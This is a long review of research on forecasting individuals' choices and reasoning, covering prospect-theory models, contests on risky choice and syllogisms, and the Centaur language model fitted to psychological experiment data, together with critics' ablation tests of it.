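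A forecaster who hadn't seen someone's choices would have trouble guessing their group from their personal characteristics. All the characteristics together explained at most 3.5% of the variation in how likely people were to belong to a given group. Men were 7 percentage points more likely than women to belong to the first group, and people with less financial knowledge were 5 points more likely to belong to the third. Age, education and employment did not significantly predict someone's group. Even when judged by their choices, 40 of the 201 people had less than a 50% probability of belonging to any one group.

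With enough answers from each person, a forecaster can give everyone their own parameters. *Using methods from machine learning to evaluate behavioral models of choice* (Peysakhovich and Naecker, 2017) did this with 6,000 choices by over 600 people, or about ten choices each. It used machine learning to estimate how much of the data a theory could explain. For lotteries with known probabilities, expected utility with decision weights and individual parameters predicted held-out choices as well as machine learning did. When people did not know the probabilities, two standard theories did worse than machine learning.

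Predicting as well as a machine learning algorithm is weaker evidence for a theory than predicting as well as a lookup table. An algorithm may miss patterns in the data, so its error shows only that forecasts can be at least that accurate. There were also only about ten choices per person, which gave both the theory and the algorithm little information about how any individual differed from the rest.

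### Could the theory have fitted anything?

A theory may also be nearly complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data. In the version of *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* published in January 2026, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure this with a score they call restrictiveness. They invent a set of average valuations for the 25 lotteries with gains, fit the theory to it and record the remaining error. They repeat this for 1,000 invented datasets and calculate

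restrictiveness = average error of the fitted theory / average error of expected value.

The invented valuations are random, except that a lottery's value must lie between its two prizes and must rise when either prize or the chance of the larger prize increases. Restrictiveness runs from 0, for a theory that can fit every such dataset perfectly, to 1, for a theory that never does better than expected value.

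CPT had a restrictiveness of 0.28, meaning that it removed 72% of the benchmark's error even on invented data, so the 95% it removed on the real data is less impressive than it seems. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to outcomes worse than the lottery's certainty equivalent, was more restrictive, at 0.47, but only 27% complete, because it rules out much of what the students did.

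The measure can also show which parameters are worth including. In the 2020 draft, a model with only a curved value function was 18% complete and had a restrictiveness of 0.81. Adding γ, which controls how strongly the weighting function bends, raised completeness to 84% and lowered restrictiveness to 0.43. Then adding δ, which moves the whole weighting function up or down, raised completeness only to 95% and lowered restrictiveness to 0.29. The bend in the weighting function therefore accounts for most of CPT's success. CPT is also less flexible with more complicated lotteries, and its restrictiveness was 0.50 on a set of lotteries with three outcomes each.

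CPT remains flexible when people are divided into groups, because with separate parameters for each group it can fit each group's average about as easily as the overall average. A good fit within every group is therefore weak evidence that the group's members think as CPT describes. This flexibility is also a risk when researchers fit the theory to one person, because it can fit that person's accidental answers.

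### Predicting the spread of answers

*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) removes this flexibility by not fitting the theories to the data. Einsiedler took plausible parameter values from a meta-analysis of earlier research and drew from them at random to predict the Zurich valuations. The score is the average completeness of the predictions from these draws.

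CPT kept 66% of the completeness it reaches when fitted to the data, expected utility kept 85%, and disappointment aversion kept 3%. CPT still predicted best, because expected utility's completeness was much lower when fitted. Averaging the forecasts from all the draws would do at least as well as these scores, because the squared error of an average forecast is never higher than the average squared error of the separate forecasts.

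The parameter values can also differ from person to person. A theory then predicts a distribution of valuations for each lottery, such as how many people would value it below 5 francs and how many above 15. Einsiedler scored these predictions with a rule that compares the predicted and observed distributions at every possible value. Expected utility and disappointment aversion could not produce as much variation as the students showed, a failure that comparing averages would not reveal.

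Predicting the distribution correctly is still easier than predicting a person. Suppose that for each of two lotteries, half the students give a value of 10 francs and half give 20. The same students might give the high value both times, so that one answer predicts the other perfectly, or the two answers might be unrelated. Either way, the distribution for each lottery is the same, so scoring the lotteries separately cannot distinguish the two cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to follow the same people from one lottery to the next, as Fudenberg and colleagues did with their three groups.

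## Fifty-eight models of risky choice fitted person by person

Researchers who follow people across many lotteries can also fit a theory to each person separately instead of to groups. *The Wisdom of Model Crowds* (He, Analytis and Bhatia, 2021) does this with 58 published models of risky choice. It uses 19 datasets in which 825 people made 76,910 choices between two gambles, each with known probabilities and at most two outcomes. Each person answered between 50 and 150 problems.

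He and colleagues split each person's choices into ten parts, fitted every model to nine of them and predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had a forecast for every choice. Each forecast therefore depended only on that person's answers to other problems. Contestants in 2018 had such answers too, but they also knew how other people had answered the problem they were forecasting.

In the 12 datasets with gains only, the best model was a dual-systems model, in which deliberation and emotion both influence the choice. Its error rate, the share of choices where it gave the chosen option a probability below 50%, was about 16%. In the seven datasets that mixed gains and losses, two versions of CPT did best, and the lowest error rate was about 29%. He and colleagues caution that the mixed problems may have been harder, for instance because the gambles were closer in expected value. People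 in the retests described earlier reversed between 10% and 34% of their answers, so there may not be much room to improve on these error rates.

### Choosing one model per person

The best model varied from person to person, and many of the 58 came first for at least 2% of people. This is weak evidence that people use many different strategies, because if all the models were equally good and chance decided which came first, each would be expected to come first for 1/58 of people, or about 1.7%.

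He and colleagues tested whether a forecaster could use these differences. For each person, they picked the model that best fitted the training choices, after a penalty for extra parameters, and used it to predict the remaining choices. This worked less well than using the best overall model for everyone. With so few choices per person, the model that fits the training choices best often does so by chance. The runner-up in the 2018 contest chose between two forecasts for each person in a similar way, and did no better than the average baseline.

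Averaging the forecasts of several models, which He and colleagues call a model crowd, worked better. The simplest crowd gives all models equal weight, and another averages the ten that best fitted the person's training choices. In a third, the contribution crowd, a model gets weight only if adding it to the others improves the fit to those choices. The table shows the share of people for whom each crowd had a lower squared error than a single model.

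| Crowd | Beats the best overall model, gains | Beats the best overall model, mixed | Beats the person's best-fitting model, gains | Beats the person's best-fitting model, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models equally | 16% | 51% | 25% | 53% |
| Ten best-fitting models | 68% | 74% | 71% | 69% |
| Contribution crowd | 64% | 73% | 66% | 67% |

### Testing the same models on strangers

These errors don't show how much a person's own choices improve a forecast, because every forecast used them. Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, repeated the comparison and also tested the models on people whose choices had not been used to fit them.

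They first dropped four of the 19 datasets. In three, all from one experiment, the problem numbers in the raw data did not match the original ones, which distorted the models' scores. In the fourth, participants had answered many problems twice in one session, so the same problem could appear in both the training and test data, and a model could score well by reproducing the earlier answer. The other 15 datasets contained 1,565 problems.

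Agassi and Plonsky also added BEAST, which combines expected value with a few imagined outcomes. He et al. had left it out because it makes forecasts by simulation instead of with a formula, so it is slow to fit. Including BEAST mattered because the two lines of research disagreed. CPT had performed best for individuals, but in the 2015 contest the best of three CPT variants had an error 87% higher than BEAST's.

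The original BEAST has some restrictions that its developers added to save parameters. Agassi and Plonsky relaxed them in a version called AdaBEAST:

- Each of the three biased sampling tools has its own probability of use. In BEAST, all three are equally likely.
- The number of imagined outcomes follows a geometric distribution, so it is usually small but can be large. The chance of imagining exactly k outcomes is (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, and the average is 1/p.
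- Expected value no longer enters the decision directly. A simulated person can still come close to it by imagining many outcomes with the unbiased tool.

Agassi and Plonsky first tested the models on what they call familiar people, fitting each model to a person's own choices, as He and colleagues had done. AdaBEAST ranked fifth among the behavioural models in the mixed datasets and tenth in the gains-only datasets. The original BEAST was mediocre in the mixed datasets and poor in the gains-only ones, where its MSE was 0.089 higher than AdaBEAST's. BEAST's large weight on expected value again seems to have been part of the problem. With its weights free to vary, AdaBEAST used the unbiased tool 52% of the time in the mixed datasets and 37% in the gains-only ones.

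In the second test, Agassi and Plonsky treated each person as unknown. They predicted a person's choice by averaging a model's forecasts for everyone else in the dataset who had faced the same problem. None of those forecasts used anyone's answer to that problem. The table shows how much each model's MSE exceeded that of the best version of CPT in the mixed datasets.

| Model | Familiar people | Unknown people |
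|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0138 | 0.0014 |
| AdaBEAST | 0.0054 | 0.0016 |

(The figure of 0.0138 adds BEAST's distance from AdaBEAST to AdaBEAST's distance from CPT.)

CPT's clear lead on familiar people nearly disappeared on unknown people, where neither difference was statistically significant. On gains, salience theory, in which people give more weight to outcomes that stand out, predicted unknown people best. AdaBEAST's MSE was 0.0021 higher than salience theory's, but this difference was not significant either.

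### What knowing the person was worth

A model's gain from personal data is its error for unknown people minus its error for familiar ones. The two columns imply that CPT's gain was 0.0124 larger than BEAST's and 0.0038 larger than AdaBEAST's. If personal data did not make BEAST's forecasts worse, CPT's gain was at least 0.0124.

Turning this into a percentage requires the size of CPT's error. If CPT's probabilities are well calibrated and fall on the wrong side of 50% for 29% of choices, its MSE must be between 0.29/2 = 0.145 and 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.206. Knowing the person would then have reduced CPT's error by roughly 6% to 8%, or by more if BEAST gained too. This estimate is loose because the 29% comes from all seven mixed datasets, including the three with mismatched problem numbers, and because fitting a model to one person can make its forecasts worse.

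Even with a gain of this size over its forecast for a stranger, CPT might not beat the average baseline, which uses other people's actual answers to the problem. Agassi and Plonsky's models had to predict how an average person would answer a new problem, and some of the benefit of personal data could come from correcting errors in that prediction. If CPT predicts too much caution for everyone on some type of gamble, fitting it to each person may partly correct the error without capturing how that person differs from others.

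### Why the ranking changes

Suppose half the people in an experiment take a certain gamble 90% of the time and the other half take it 10% of the time. A flexible model with enough data on each person forecasts 0.9 for the first half and 0.1 for the second, and has an MSE of 0.09. A rigid model that forecasts 0.5 for everyone has an MSE of 0.25. For an unknown person, the flexible model's forecast is the average of its individual forecasts, 0.5, so both models have an MSE of 0.25.

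CPT resembles the flexible model because, as the work on restrictiveness showed, it can fit a wide range of patterns, including one person's peculiarities. BEAST's developers designed it to predict new groups of people, and its forecasts vary less with its parameters. Agassi and Plonsky suggest that this also makes its forecast for an average person less noisy. A rigid model can therefore score better on people it wasn't fitted to without describing any individual more accurately.

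The choice of problems also mattered. AdaBEAST beat all 58 models on familiar people in the only two datasets made up entirely of randomly selected problems, though these had only 90 participants in total. BEAST's worst results on gains came mainly from experiments by Neil Stewart and colleagues, who designed their problems to show that the set of gambles people see affects their choices. Flexible models can adapt to such effects more easily.

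These results also weaken He and colleagues' conclusion that curved values for payoffs and distorted probabilities are key psychological mechanisms. They had found that models with both predicted best. AdaBEAST has neither and still ranked among the best models, so accurate predictions do not require them.

### The difficulty of fitting one person

In *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014) used a version of CPT with seven parameters for each individual: one for the curve of the value function, one for loss aversion, two for the shape of the weighting function for gains, two for its shape for losses, and one for how consistently the person picks the better option. Each choice shows only which of two gambles the person picked, and some choices are mistakes.

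Different parameter values can also imply the same choices. Consider a 50% chance of winning some prize and nothing otherwise. A person with a linear value function who gives the 50% chance a weight of 0.40 values this gamble at 40% of the prize. A person with the value function x^0.7 who gives it a weight of 0.53 values it the same, because 0.53^(1/0.7) is also 0.40. Choices between such gambles and sure amounts can't show which description is right, no matter how many are collected. *Measuring the Time Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences* notes this kind of dependence between parameters, which means that a person's estimates can change a lot between sessions without much change in the preferences they imply. The severity of the problem depends on the choice problems a study uses and on the person. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* reports that some parameter values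 are easier to recover than others.

An example with loss aversion shows how a personal fit can predict worse than the group's parameters. In it, people accept or reject gambles with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10 francs. Each person prefers to accept if the possible win is more than λ times the possible loss. Nine people in ten have a λ of 2, and the tenth has a λ of 2.5. Everyone goes against their preference by mistake 20% of the time. The forecaster sees each person answer four gambles once, with possible wins of 12, 17, 22 and 27 francs, and must predict their answer to a gamble with a possible win of 23 francs.

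One approach gives each person the λ (1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3) that agrees with the most answers. If someone with a λ of 2 makes only one mistake, rejecting the 22-franc gamble, the best-fitting λ becomes 2.5. The forecaster then predicts a 20% chance that this person will accept the new gamble, when the real chance is 80%. If the forecaster settles ties at random, mistakes like this lead to the wrong prediction for 24.2% of people, so the MSE is 0.16 + 0.242 × 0.6² = 0.247. Using a λ of 2 for everyone gives the wrong prediction for only 10% of people, so the MSE is 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.196.

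This result reverses when each person answers each gamble five times instead of once. The personal fit then puts only about 6% of people on the wrong side, and its MSE falls to about 0.18. But real models have more parameters than this one, so they need more choices.

### Using the group to fit the individual

Hierarchical fitting combines the two approaches. It assumes that people's parameters come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution together with each person's parameters. This applies the shrinkage described in the first section to a model's parameters.

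In the example, someone with a λ of 2.5 is four times as likely to reject the 22-franc gamble as someone with a λ of 2, but people with a λ of 2 are nine times as common. The odds are therefore 9 to 4 that a person who rejects it has a λ of 2. The forecast for the 23-franc gamble is

9/13 × 0.8 + 4/13 × 0.2 = 0.62.

Forecasting everyone this way gives an MSE of 0.187, lower than either the separate fits or a common λ. The average baseline forecasts a 0.74 probability of acceptance for everyone, which gives an MSE of 0.192. So even the best use of the four answers reduces the baseline's MSE by only 3%.

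Real forecasters have to estimate the group's distribution as well. In a simulation, *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory* (2011) recovered the true parameters somewhat more accurately with a hierarchical method than with separate fits. Scheibehenne and Pachur point out that the simulated people all had the same parameters, which is when pulling everyone towards the average works best. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Murphy and ten Brincke, 2018) also reports more reliable estimates for individuals, using real choices.

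### Do personal parameters predict later choices?

Glöckner and Pachur found that people's CPT parameters persist to some degree over a week, particularly in a simple version of the theory. They also tested how well these parameters predict choices. Each of the 64 participants answered 138 problems in each of two sessions, and 38 of the problems appeared in both. CPT with parameters fitted to each person predicted individual choices better than CPT with fixed parameters, expected value or several simple rules.

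So personal parameters help predict a person's choices. But the fixed version of CPT had no adjustable parameters, so some of the improvement may come from adapting CPT to this group and these problems. Comparing the individual fits with a single set of parameters fitted to all 64 participants would isolate the value of fitting each person separately.

Scheibehenne and Pachur used the same data to compare hierarchical fitting with fitting each person separately, for both CPT and a rival four-parameter theory. Hierarchical fitting brought each person's estimates from the two sessions closer together. It also improved predictions when they were scored by the probability the model had assigned to the observed choices. It did no better on another measure of predictive accuracy and did not increase the correlation between the sessions.

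Smaller changes in parameter estimates between sessions are weak evidence that a method describes individuals better. Giving everyone the same parameters in both sessions would produce no change, but would reveal nothing about how people differ. The correlation between sessions is more informative because it shows whether people with high estimates in the first session also had high ones in the second. Scheibehenne and Pachur attribute the mixed results to strong correlations between some of the parameters, which make the individual parameters hard to identify and can cause hierarchical fitting to shrink them too much.

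### Individuals who learn from experience

In all of these tests, people received a description of the gambles. Sharma and Dutt (2017), in *Modeling decisions from experience*, studied people who instead sampled outcomes before choosing. They fitted several models to individual choices from the sampling condition of the 2010 contest, then tested them on two other datasets.

Some of the models, such as CPT, used one set of parameters for everyone. Sharma and Dutt call these aggregate models. The others, BEAST and Ensemble, drew each simulated person's parameters at random from a distribution. Sharma and Dutt call these hierarchical, but unlike hierarchical fitting, these models do not estimate anything about a particular participant.

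On problems similar to those used for fitting, the aggregate models predicted individuals better than the models that allow for differences between people. A likely reason is that a random draw makes simulated people differ without matching them to the right participants. If 65% of people take a gamble, predicting that everyone will take it is right 65% of the time. Predicting that a random 65% will take it and the rest won't is right only 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time, even though these predictions vary as much as the people do.

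CPT predicted best on the similar problems. On a more challenging dataset, two models based on the sampled outcomes did better: the natural-mean heuristic, which picks the option with the higher average in the sample, and instance-based learning, which gives more weight to outcomes that the person saw often or recently. These models can give two people different forecasts for the same problem without assuming that their tastes differ, because they may have seen different outcomes. This fits the Kanpur retest, where people repeated their choices far more often when both sets of samples favoured the same option. A forecaster who knows what someone has seen may therefore be able to predict their choice without having observed any earlier ones.

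## The contest to predict individual syllogistic reasoning

Researchers who study logical reasoning have also held a contest to predict individuals' answers. Participants read two premises that link three categories, such as "All bakers are artists" and "All chemists are bakers", and say what follows about the two categories that neither premise links directly. The premises and the conclusion form a syllogism. In this example, it follows that all chemists are artists. Dietz Saldanha and Schambach (2019), in *Human Syllogistic Reasoning*, report that 48% of participants in earlier experiments drew this conclusion, while 35% wrongly concluded that all artists are chemists.

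Each of the two premises uses one of four quantifiers ("all", "some", "no" or "some ... not"), which gives 16 combinations. The shared category can come first or second in each premise, so there are four arrangements and 64 problems in all. A conclusion can use any of the four quantifiers and put either of the other two categories first, which gives eight possible answers. The ninth is "no valid conclusion", which is correct for 37 of the 64 problems.

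Many people make the same mistakes. For example, if no artists are bakers and some bakers are chemists, then some chemists are not artists, but 53% of participants concluded that no artists are chemists.

### Predicting one person at a time

In a first contest, the University of Freiburg's *Syllogism Challenge 2017*, entrants predicted the share of people who would give each answer. Antonis Kakas won with a root mean squared error of 0.067. The organisers had given entrants other people's answers from earlier experiments, and using those answers directly as the forecast gave an error of 0.061, lower than any entry's.

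*Predicting Individual Human Reasoning* (Ragni, Riesterer and Khemlani, 2019) then announced the PRECORE challenge, in which models had to predict each individual's answers. A model could first train on other people's answers. The software then tested it on one person at a time, presenting the problems in the order that person had seen them. For each problem, the model had to choose exactly one of the nine possible answers. The software then revealed the person's real answer, and the model could adapt before the next problem. Models were scored on accuracy, the share of answers they predicted correctly.

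The baseline predicted that each person would give the most frequent answer among the training participants. It adapts the average baseline to a task with separate answers instead of a choice rate. In the problem about bakers, a model that predicts "all chemists are artists" for everyone is right for 48% of people, and one that predicts any other single answer is right for at most 35%. A theory that predicts the same answer for everyone therefore cannot beat this baseline, even if it describes the typical reasoner perfectly.

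### Accuracy of the established theories

Riesterer, Brand and Ragni (2019), in *Predictive Modeling of Individual Human Cognition*, tested seven theories on 139 people who had answered all 64 problems online. They took each theory's predictions from published tables.

| Model | How it arrives at an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks one of the nine answers | 11.4% |
| Matching | Uses the quantifier of the premise that makes a claim about the fewest things | 17.7% |
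| Probability Heuristics Model (PHM) | Uses the quantifier of the less informative premise | 20.3% |
| Atmosphere | Uses the quantifier that the overall tone of the premises suggests | 24.8% |
| Mental models | Imagines cases that fit the premises and may look for counterexamples | 25.4% |
| PSYCOP | Applies rules of formal proof | 29.0% |
| Conversion | Reads "all A are B" as also meaning "all B are A" | 31.9% |
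| Verbal models | Interprets the premises repeatedly until a conclusion emerges | 34.1% |
| Most frequent answer | Copies the most common answer of the other 138 people | 44.3% |
| Autoencoder | Neural network that fills in the gaps in a person's record of answers | 48.0% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Neural network that trains further on each answer the person gives | 48.3% |

The best theory was ten points below the baseline, so these theories did not describe even the typical reasoner well. On a separate dataset of 32 people, always predicting "no valid conclusion" was right 25% of the time, more often than four of the seven theories.

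The theories scored much higher in earlier evaluations, with 71% to 84% of predictions correct, but those evaluations tested whether a theory could tell common answers from rare ones, and gave credit for every rare answer it ruled out. If two of the nine answers to a problem are common, a theory that rules out all nine is correct about seven of them, or 78%. The tables also simplify some of the theories and leave out any parameters that could differ between people.

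### The two entries

Two teams entered. *Predicting Human Responses to Syllogism Tasks Following the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (Wilhelm and Kern-Isberner, 2021) describes Marco Wilhelm's model, which turns the premises into probabilities. It treats "all" as 100%, "some" as 65%, "some ... not" as 15% and "no" as 0%. It then calculates how likely a member of one outer category is to belong to the other, assuming as little as possible beyond the premises, and picks the quantifier closest to the result. If none fits, it predicts "no valid conclusion". The model reached 35% accuracy on the 139 people. Wilhelm also submitted a version that first checked whether a person reasoned like the model.

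Dietz Saldanha and Schambach assumed that people fall into clusters that interpret the premises differently. People in one cluster, for example, treat "some" as "all". If they read "some bakers are chemists" to mean that bakers and chemists are the same people, they will conclude from "no artists are bakers" that no artists are chemists. The set that performed best on public data had six clusters. Three used different combinations of reasoning principles, one followed the tone of the premises, one gave the most frequent answer, and one always answered "no valid conclusion".

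For a new person, the model starts by predicting the most frequent answer. Each time the person answers, every cluster that predicted the answer gains a point. After every five answers, the model switches to the cluster with the most points.

The organisers tested the entries on 53 people from an unpublished laboratory experiment, training on 52 of them to predict the remaining one. *CCOBRA and the PRECORE Modeling Challenge* (Riesterer, July 2019) presents the results in a chart that appears to rank the models from worst to best. On that reading, Dietz Saldanha and Schambach won. Two of their three versions beat the baseline, while both of Wilhelm's fell short of it. The bars are not labelled with exact scores, so the winner's margin is hard to judge.

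The organisers' own model, TransSet, which in its original form gives everyone the same answer, also appears slightly above the baseline. This is possible because the baseline estimates the most frequent answer from the training participants. Suppose 20 of the 53 people give one answer and 20 give another. Leaving out one person from either group makes the other group's answer more frequent, so the baseline is wrong about all 40. A model that always gives one of the two answers is right about 20 of them.

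A later paper by Dietz Saldanha and Schambach, *A Computational Approach for Predicting Individuals' Response Patterns in Human Syllogistic Reasoning*, gives a better idea of how much clusters improve predictions. An algorithm sorted the 139 people into four clusters by counting how many answers differed between each pair of people. The model then predicted the answers of 32 new people, using whichever cluster had best matched each person's answers so far. It was right 41% of the time, compared with 37% for predicting the most frequent answer among the 139.

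Some of this gain may come from adapting to the new group rather than to each person, because the most frequent answers fitted the new group less well than the original group. A few unusual people can also make a large difference. One of the 32 people answered "no valid conclusion" to every problem. If the most frequent answer matched half of that person's answers, correctly predicting the other half too would raise the average accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

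### Predicting people from similar people

In *Uncovering the Data-Related Limits of Human Reasoning Research*, Riesterer, Brand and Ragni (2020) applied collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's answers from patterns in other people's answers, to the 139 people. They tested two versions:

- The user-based version lets all the other people vote on the next answer. Each vote counts in proportion to how many of the target's earlier answers that person shares.
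- The item-based version looks at each answer the target has already given. It counts how often people who gave that answer also gave each possible answer to the new problem, and adds up the counts.

Neither version significantly exceeded the baseline, which was right 45% of the time. The voting rule may be part of the reason. Suppose the model has seen 20 of a person's answers. Ten people each share 14 of those answers and favour one answer to the next problem, while 30 people each share only seven and favour another. The second group wins by 210 votes to 140, although its members are less similar to the person. With weights like these, the forecast will often be the most frequent answer.

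Riesterer and colleagues also asked how much noise would explain such a low accuracy. They created 256 artificial reasoners, each of whom used one of four strategies for each arrangement of the categories, and replaced some of their answers with random ones. The accuracy of collaborative filtering fell almost in a straight line as the share of random answers rose. It matched the accuracy on real people when close to half the answers were random. (With half the answers random, even a perfect model could be right only 56% of the time, because it would guess a ninth of the random ones.)

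Riesterer and colleagues point out that the method would also fail if people used consistent strategies that the data did not reveal, for instance because 139 people were too few for the number of strategies. The result therefore does not show that people answer half the problems at random. In their simulation, telling the algorithms that the artificial reasoners used the same strategy for every problem with the same arrangement raised accuracy sharply, without any change in the noise. The item-based version also did better on real people than on artificial reasoners, which suggests that real people form groups with similar habits.

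Repeating the problems would help to separate noise from undetected strategies, as it did for choices between gambles, but each of the 139 people answered each problem only once. Two neural networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, which Riesterer and colleagues took in their 2019 paper as a sign that people's answers contained few inconsistencies. But a large network can memorise the answers of 138 people, including the random ones, so this fit does not show how noisy the answers were.

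### Fitting theories to individuals

The published tables for PHM and the theory of mental models could not be adapted to individual people. In *Do Models Capture Individuals?*, Riesterer, Brand and Ragni (2020) fitted PHM and mReasoner, a computer version of the theory of mental models, to each of the 139 people. mReasoner's parameters control how many cases a person imagines, how completely these cases reflect the premises, how readily the person looks for counterexamples, and what the person does after finding one. PHM's parameters mainly control when a person distrusts a conclusion and answers "no valid conclusion" instead.

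Fitting the parameters to each person raised the median accuracy by 6% for mReasoner and 8% for PHM, but only PHM passed the baseline, by a tiny margin. *Extending TransSet* (Brand, Riesterer and Ragni, 2020) reports medians of 45% for both PHM and the baseline, and 38% for mReasoner. In the same paper, a fitted version of TransSet that lets people differ in how strongly they avoid "no valid conclusion" reached 50%.

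The researchers fitted each model to the same 64 answers that they then scored, so these scores are not forecasts. mReasoner's result is especially poor because it stayed below the baseline even though the researchers used every answer to fit it and had 14,641 combinations of parameters to choose from. PHM did better with settings that allow for only ten kinds of reasoner.

Bischofberger and Ragni (2020) ran a fairer test in *Improving Cognitive Models for Syllogistic Reasoning*. They wrote versions of the established theories, most of which could adapt, and had each version predict every answer before receiving it. Most versions predicted substantially better than the theories' published tables. The best three (PHM, mReasoner and verbal models) almost reached the baseline.

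Mittenbühler, Brand and Ragni added the quantifiers "most" and "most ... not" in *Do Models of Syllogistic Reasoning extend to Generalized Quantifiers?* This increased the number of problems to 144 and the number of possible answers to 13. Sixty-five people answered all 144 problems.

| Model | Accuracy | Did the model use the answer it was predicting? |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | 35.6% | Not stated |
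| mReasoner, fitted to each person | 39.7% | Yes |
| PHM, fitted to each person | 41.7% | Yes |
| User-based collaborative filtering | 45.2% | No |

Neither theory was significantly better than the baseline. Mittenbühler and colleagues used a test that treats the scores of two models as if they came from different people, so it could easily miss a real difference.

Collaborative filtering did much better here than in the earlier study. Only the 12 most similar people voted, and the model weighted each vote by the cube of the voter's similarity to the person being predicted. In the example with 20 known answers, cubing the weights alone would let the ten similar people win by almost three to one. The model also had that person's other 143 answers to work from, whereas a model that predicts 64 problems in order has about 32 on average. Mittenbühler and colleagues chose the number of voters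 and the power that worked best, which probably inflates the result a little, but tuning two settings is unlikely to account for a gain of almost ten points.

### Differences from the 2018 choice contest

Nobody beat the average in the 2018 individual track, but predictions of syllogistic reasoning have beaten the corresponding baseline, usually by about four points. The number of possible answers is a more likely reason for the difference than adaptation during the test. Two people who give the same one of nine answers are more likely to think alike than two people who pick the same one of two gambles. The syllogisms also consist of the same few parts, so a habit such as reading "some" as "all" affects many of them, while the gambles had less in common. The scoring may also have helped the syllogism models. Squared error penalizes every small move away from the average in the wrong direction,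 but a model that names a single answer does no worse than the baseline unless its evidence about the person is strong enough to change that answer. Adaptation probably does not explain the difference because the 2018 entrants had each target's choices in 25 other problems from the start, about as many problems as a PRECORE model has seen halfway through the test.

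## Language models given a person's past answers

A language model can handle many kinds of task because it takes each task as text, whereas each model in the contests could handle only one kind. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) used this in *Centaur* to build one model that forecasts people's choices in a wide range of psychological experiments. *Nature* published the final version in 2025.

Centaur consists of Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and a small set of added parameters trained to predict people's choices in experiments. The training data, called Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on gambling, memory, learning and other topics. Each person's session is written as a text that gives the instructions and then, trial by trial, what the person saw, chose and received.

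When Centaur predicts a person's twentieth choice, its input includes that person's first 19 trials. Entrants in the 2018 contest knew how the people they were predicting had chosen in other problems, but Centaur's input usually includes what the person did a few seconds earlier in the same task.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% for each of two options scores 0.69. They also tested Centaur on experiments not in its training data.

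| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur's score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the option the person chose, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat these models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. The researchers did not compare Centaur with the average baseline. That baseline often does not exist in such tasks, because people who learn from feedback soon have different experiences and few others have faced exactly the same situation.

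### Personal history or knowledge of the task

Centaur and Llama receive the same texts, including the person's earlier choices, so Centaur's lead comes from its training on other people's sessions. That training could teach a model what people usually do in a task and how to use the clues in someone's earlier choices.

Those clues need not reflect anything lasting about the person. Participants in the 2015 contest repeated their previous choice about 85% of the time. On such data, a rule that gives every repeat an 85% probability would have a log loss of 0.42, far better than the 0.69 for a 50% forecast. The rule uses personal history, but it would not help predict the same person's first choice in a new problem.

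Several critics have removed parts of Centaur's input to find out which ones it uses. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, report that Centaur beat specialised models even when they removed the task and left the past choices. In other tasks, it did poorly without the past choices. They concluded that much of its advantage comes from the way people's choices depend on their previous ones.

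*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks it predicts best. Given only the past choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models in two of the tasks. It beat them in all four when Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with a command to press J every time. They took this as evidence that Centaur does not understand instructions. But the rest of the text showed that the person was not pressing J every time, so a good forecaster should also have ignored the command. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it does use some information about the task.

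The broadest test of this kind covers 27 experiments. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained smaller models on Psych-101, removed more and more of the text, and measured how much of each model's improvement over chance remained.

| What the models could read | Improvement over chance that remained |
|---|---|
| The full text | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
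| Past choices, with vague placeholders for what people saw and received | −12% |
| Past choices and a minimal list of options | −26% |

A negative figure means the forecasts were worse than giving every option the same probability. So past choices alone were not enough for these models in most tasks, and the details of what people saw and received mattered most. But the test probably understates how well past choices can predict behavior. The models were trained on complete texts, and such models can make confident mistakes when given incomplete ones. A model trained only on past choices might do better.

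The most direct way to measure how much a person's past choices add to Centaur's accuracy would be to remove them and keep everything else the same. None of the four conditions does this, so the contribution of past choices is still unknown.

There is better evidence that knowledge of the particular experiments matters. When Oh and Gobet tested their 14 trained models on new people in experiments used in training, all 14 beat the best model without such training. On 18 experiments outside the training data, only three did. Model size mattered little in the familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur.

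Oh and Gobet point out that Psych-101 does not follow any individual from one experiment to another, so it also cannot show whether personal habits carry over between tasks. Centaur can adapt to a person within a session, but its training data contains no examples of how someone who gambles boldly behaves in, say, a memory test.

### Other criticisms of Centaur

A model can also simulate a whole session, using its own earlier choices in place of a person's. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tests Centaur this way in a task where the better option changes partway through. In some runs, Centaur never adapted to the change, although it predicted people's choices well when given their earlier ones. Binz and colleagues had reported more encouraging simulations, in which Centaur earned about as much as people did when choosing between two slot machines and explored to a similar degree. *Not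 Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* found a gap between prediction and simulation in that task too. If Centaur goes wrong without a person's real choices, some of its accuracy must come from having those choices, which keep its forecasts close to what the person is doing.

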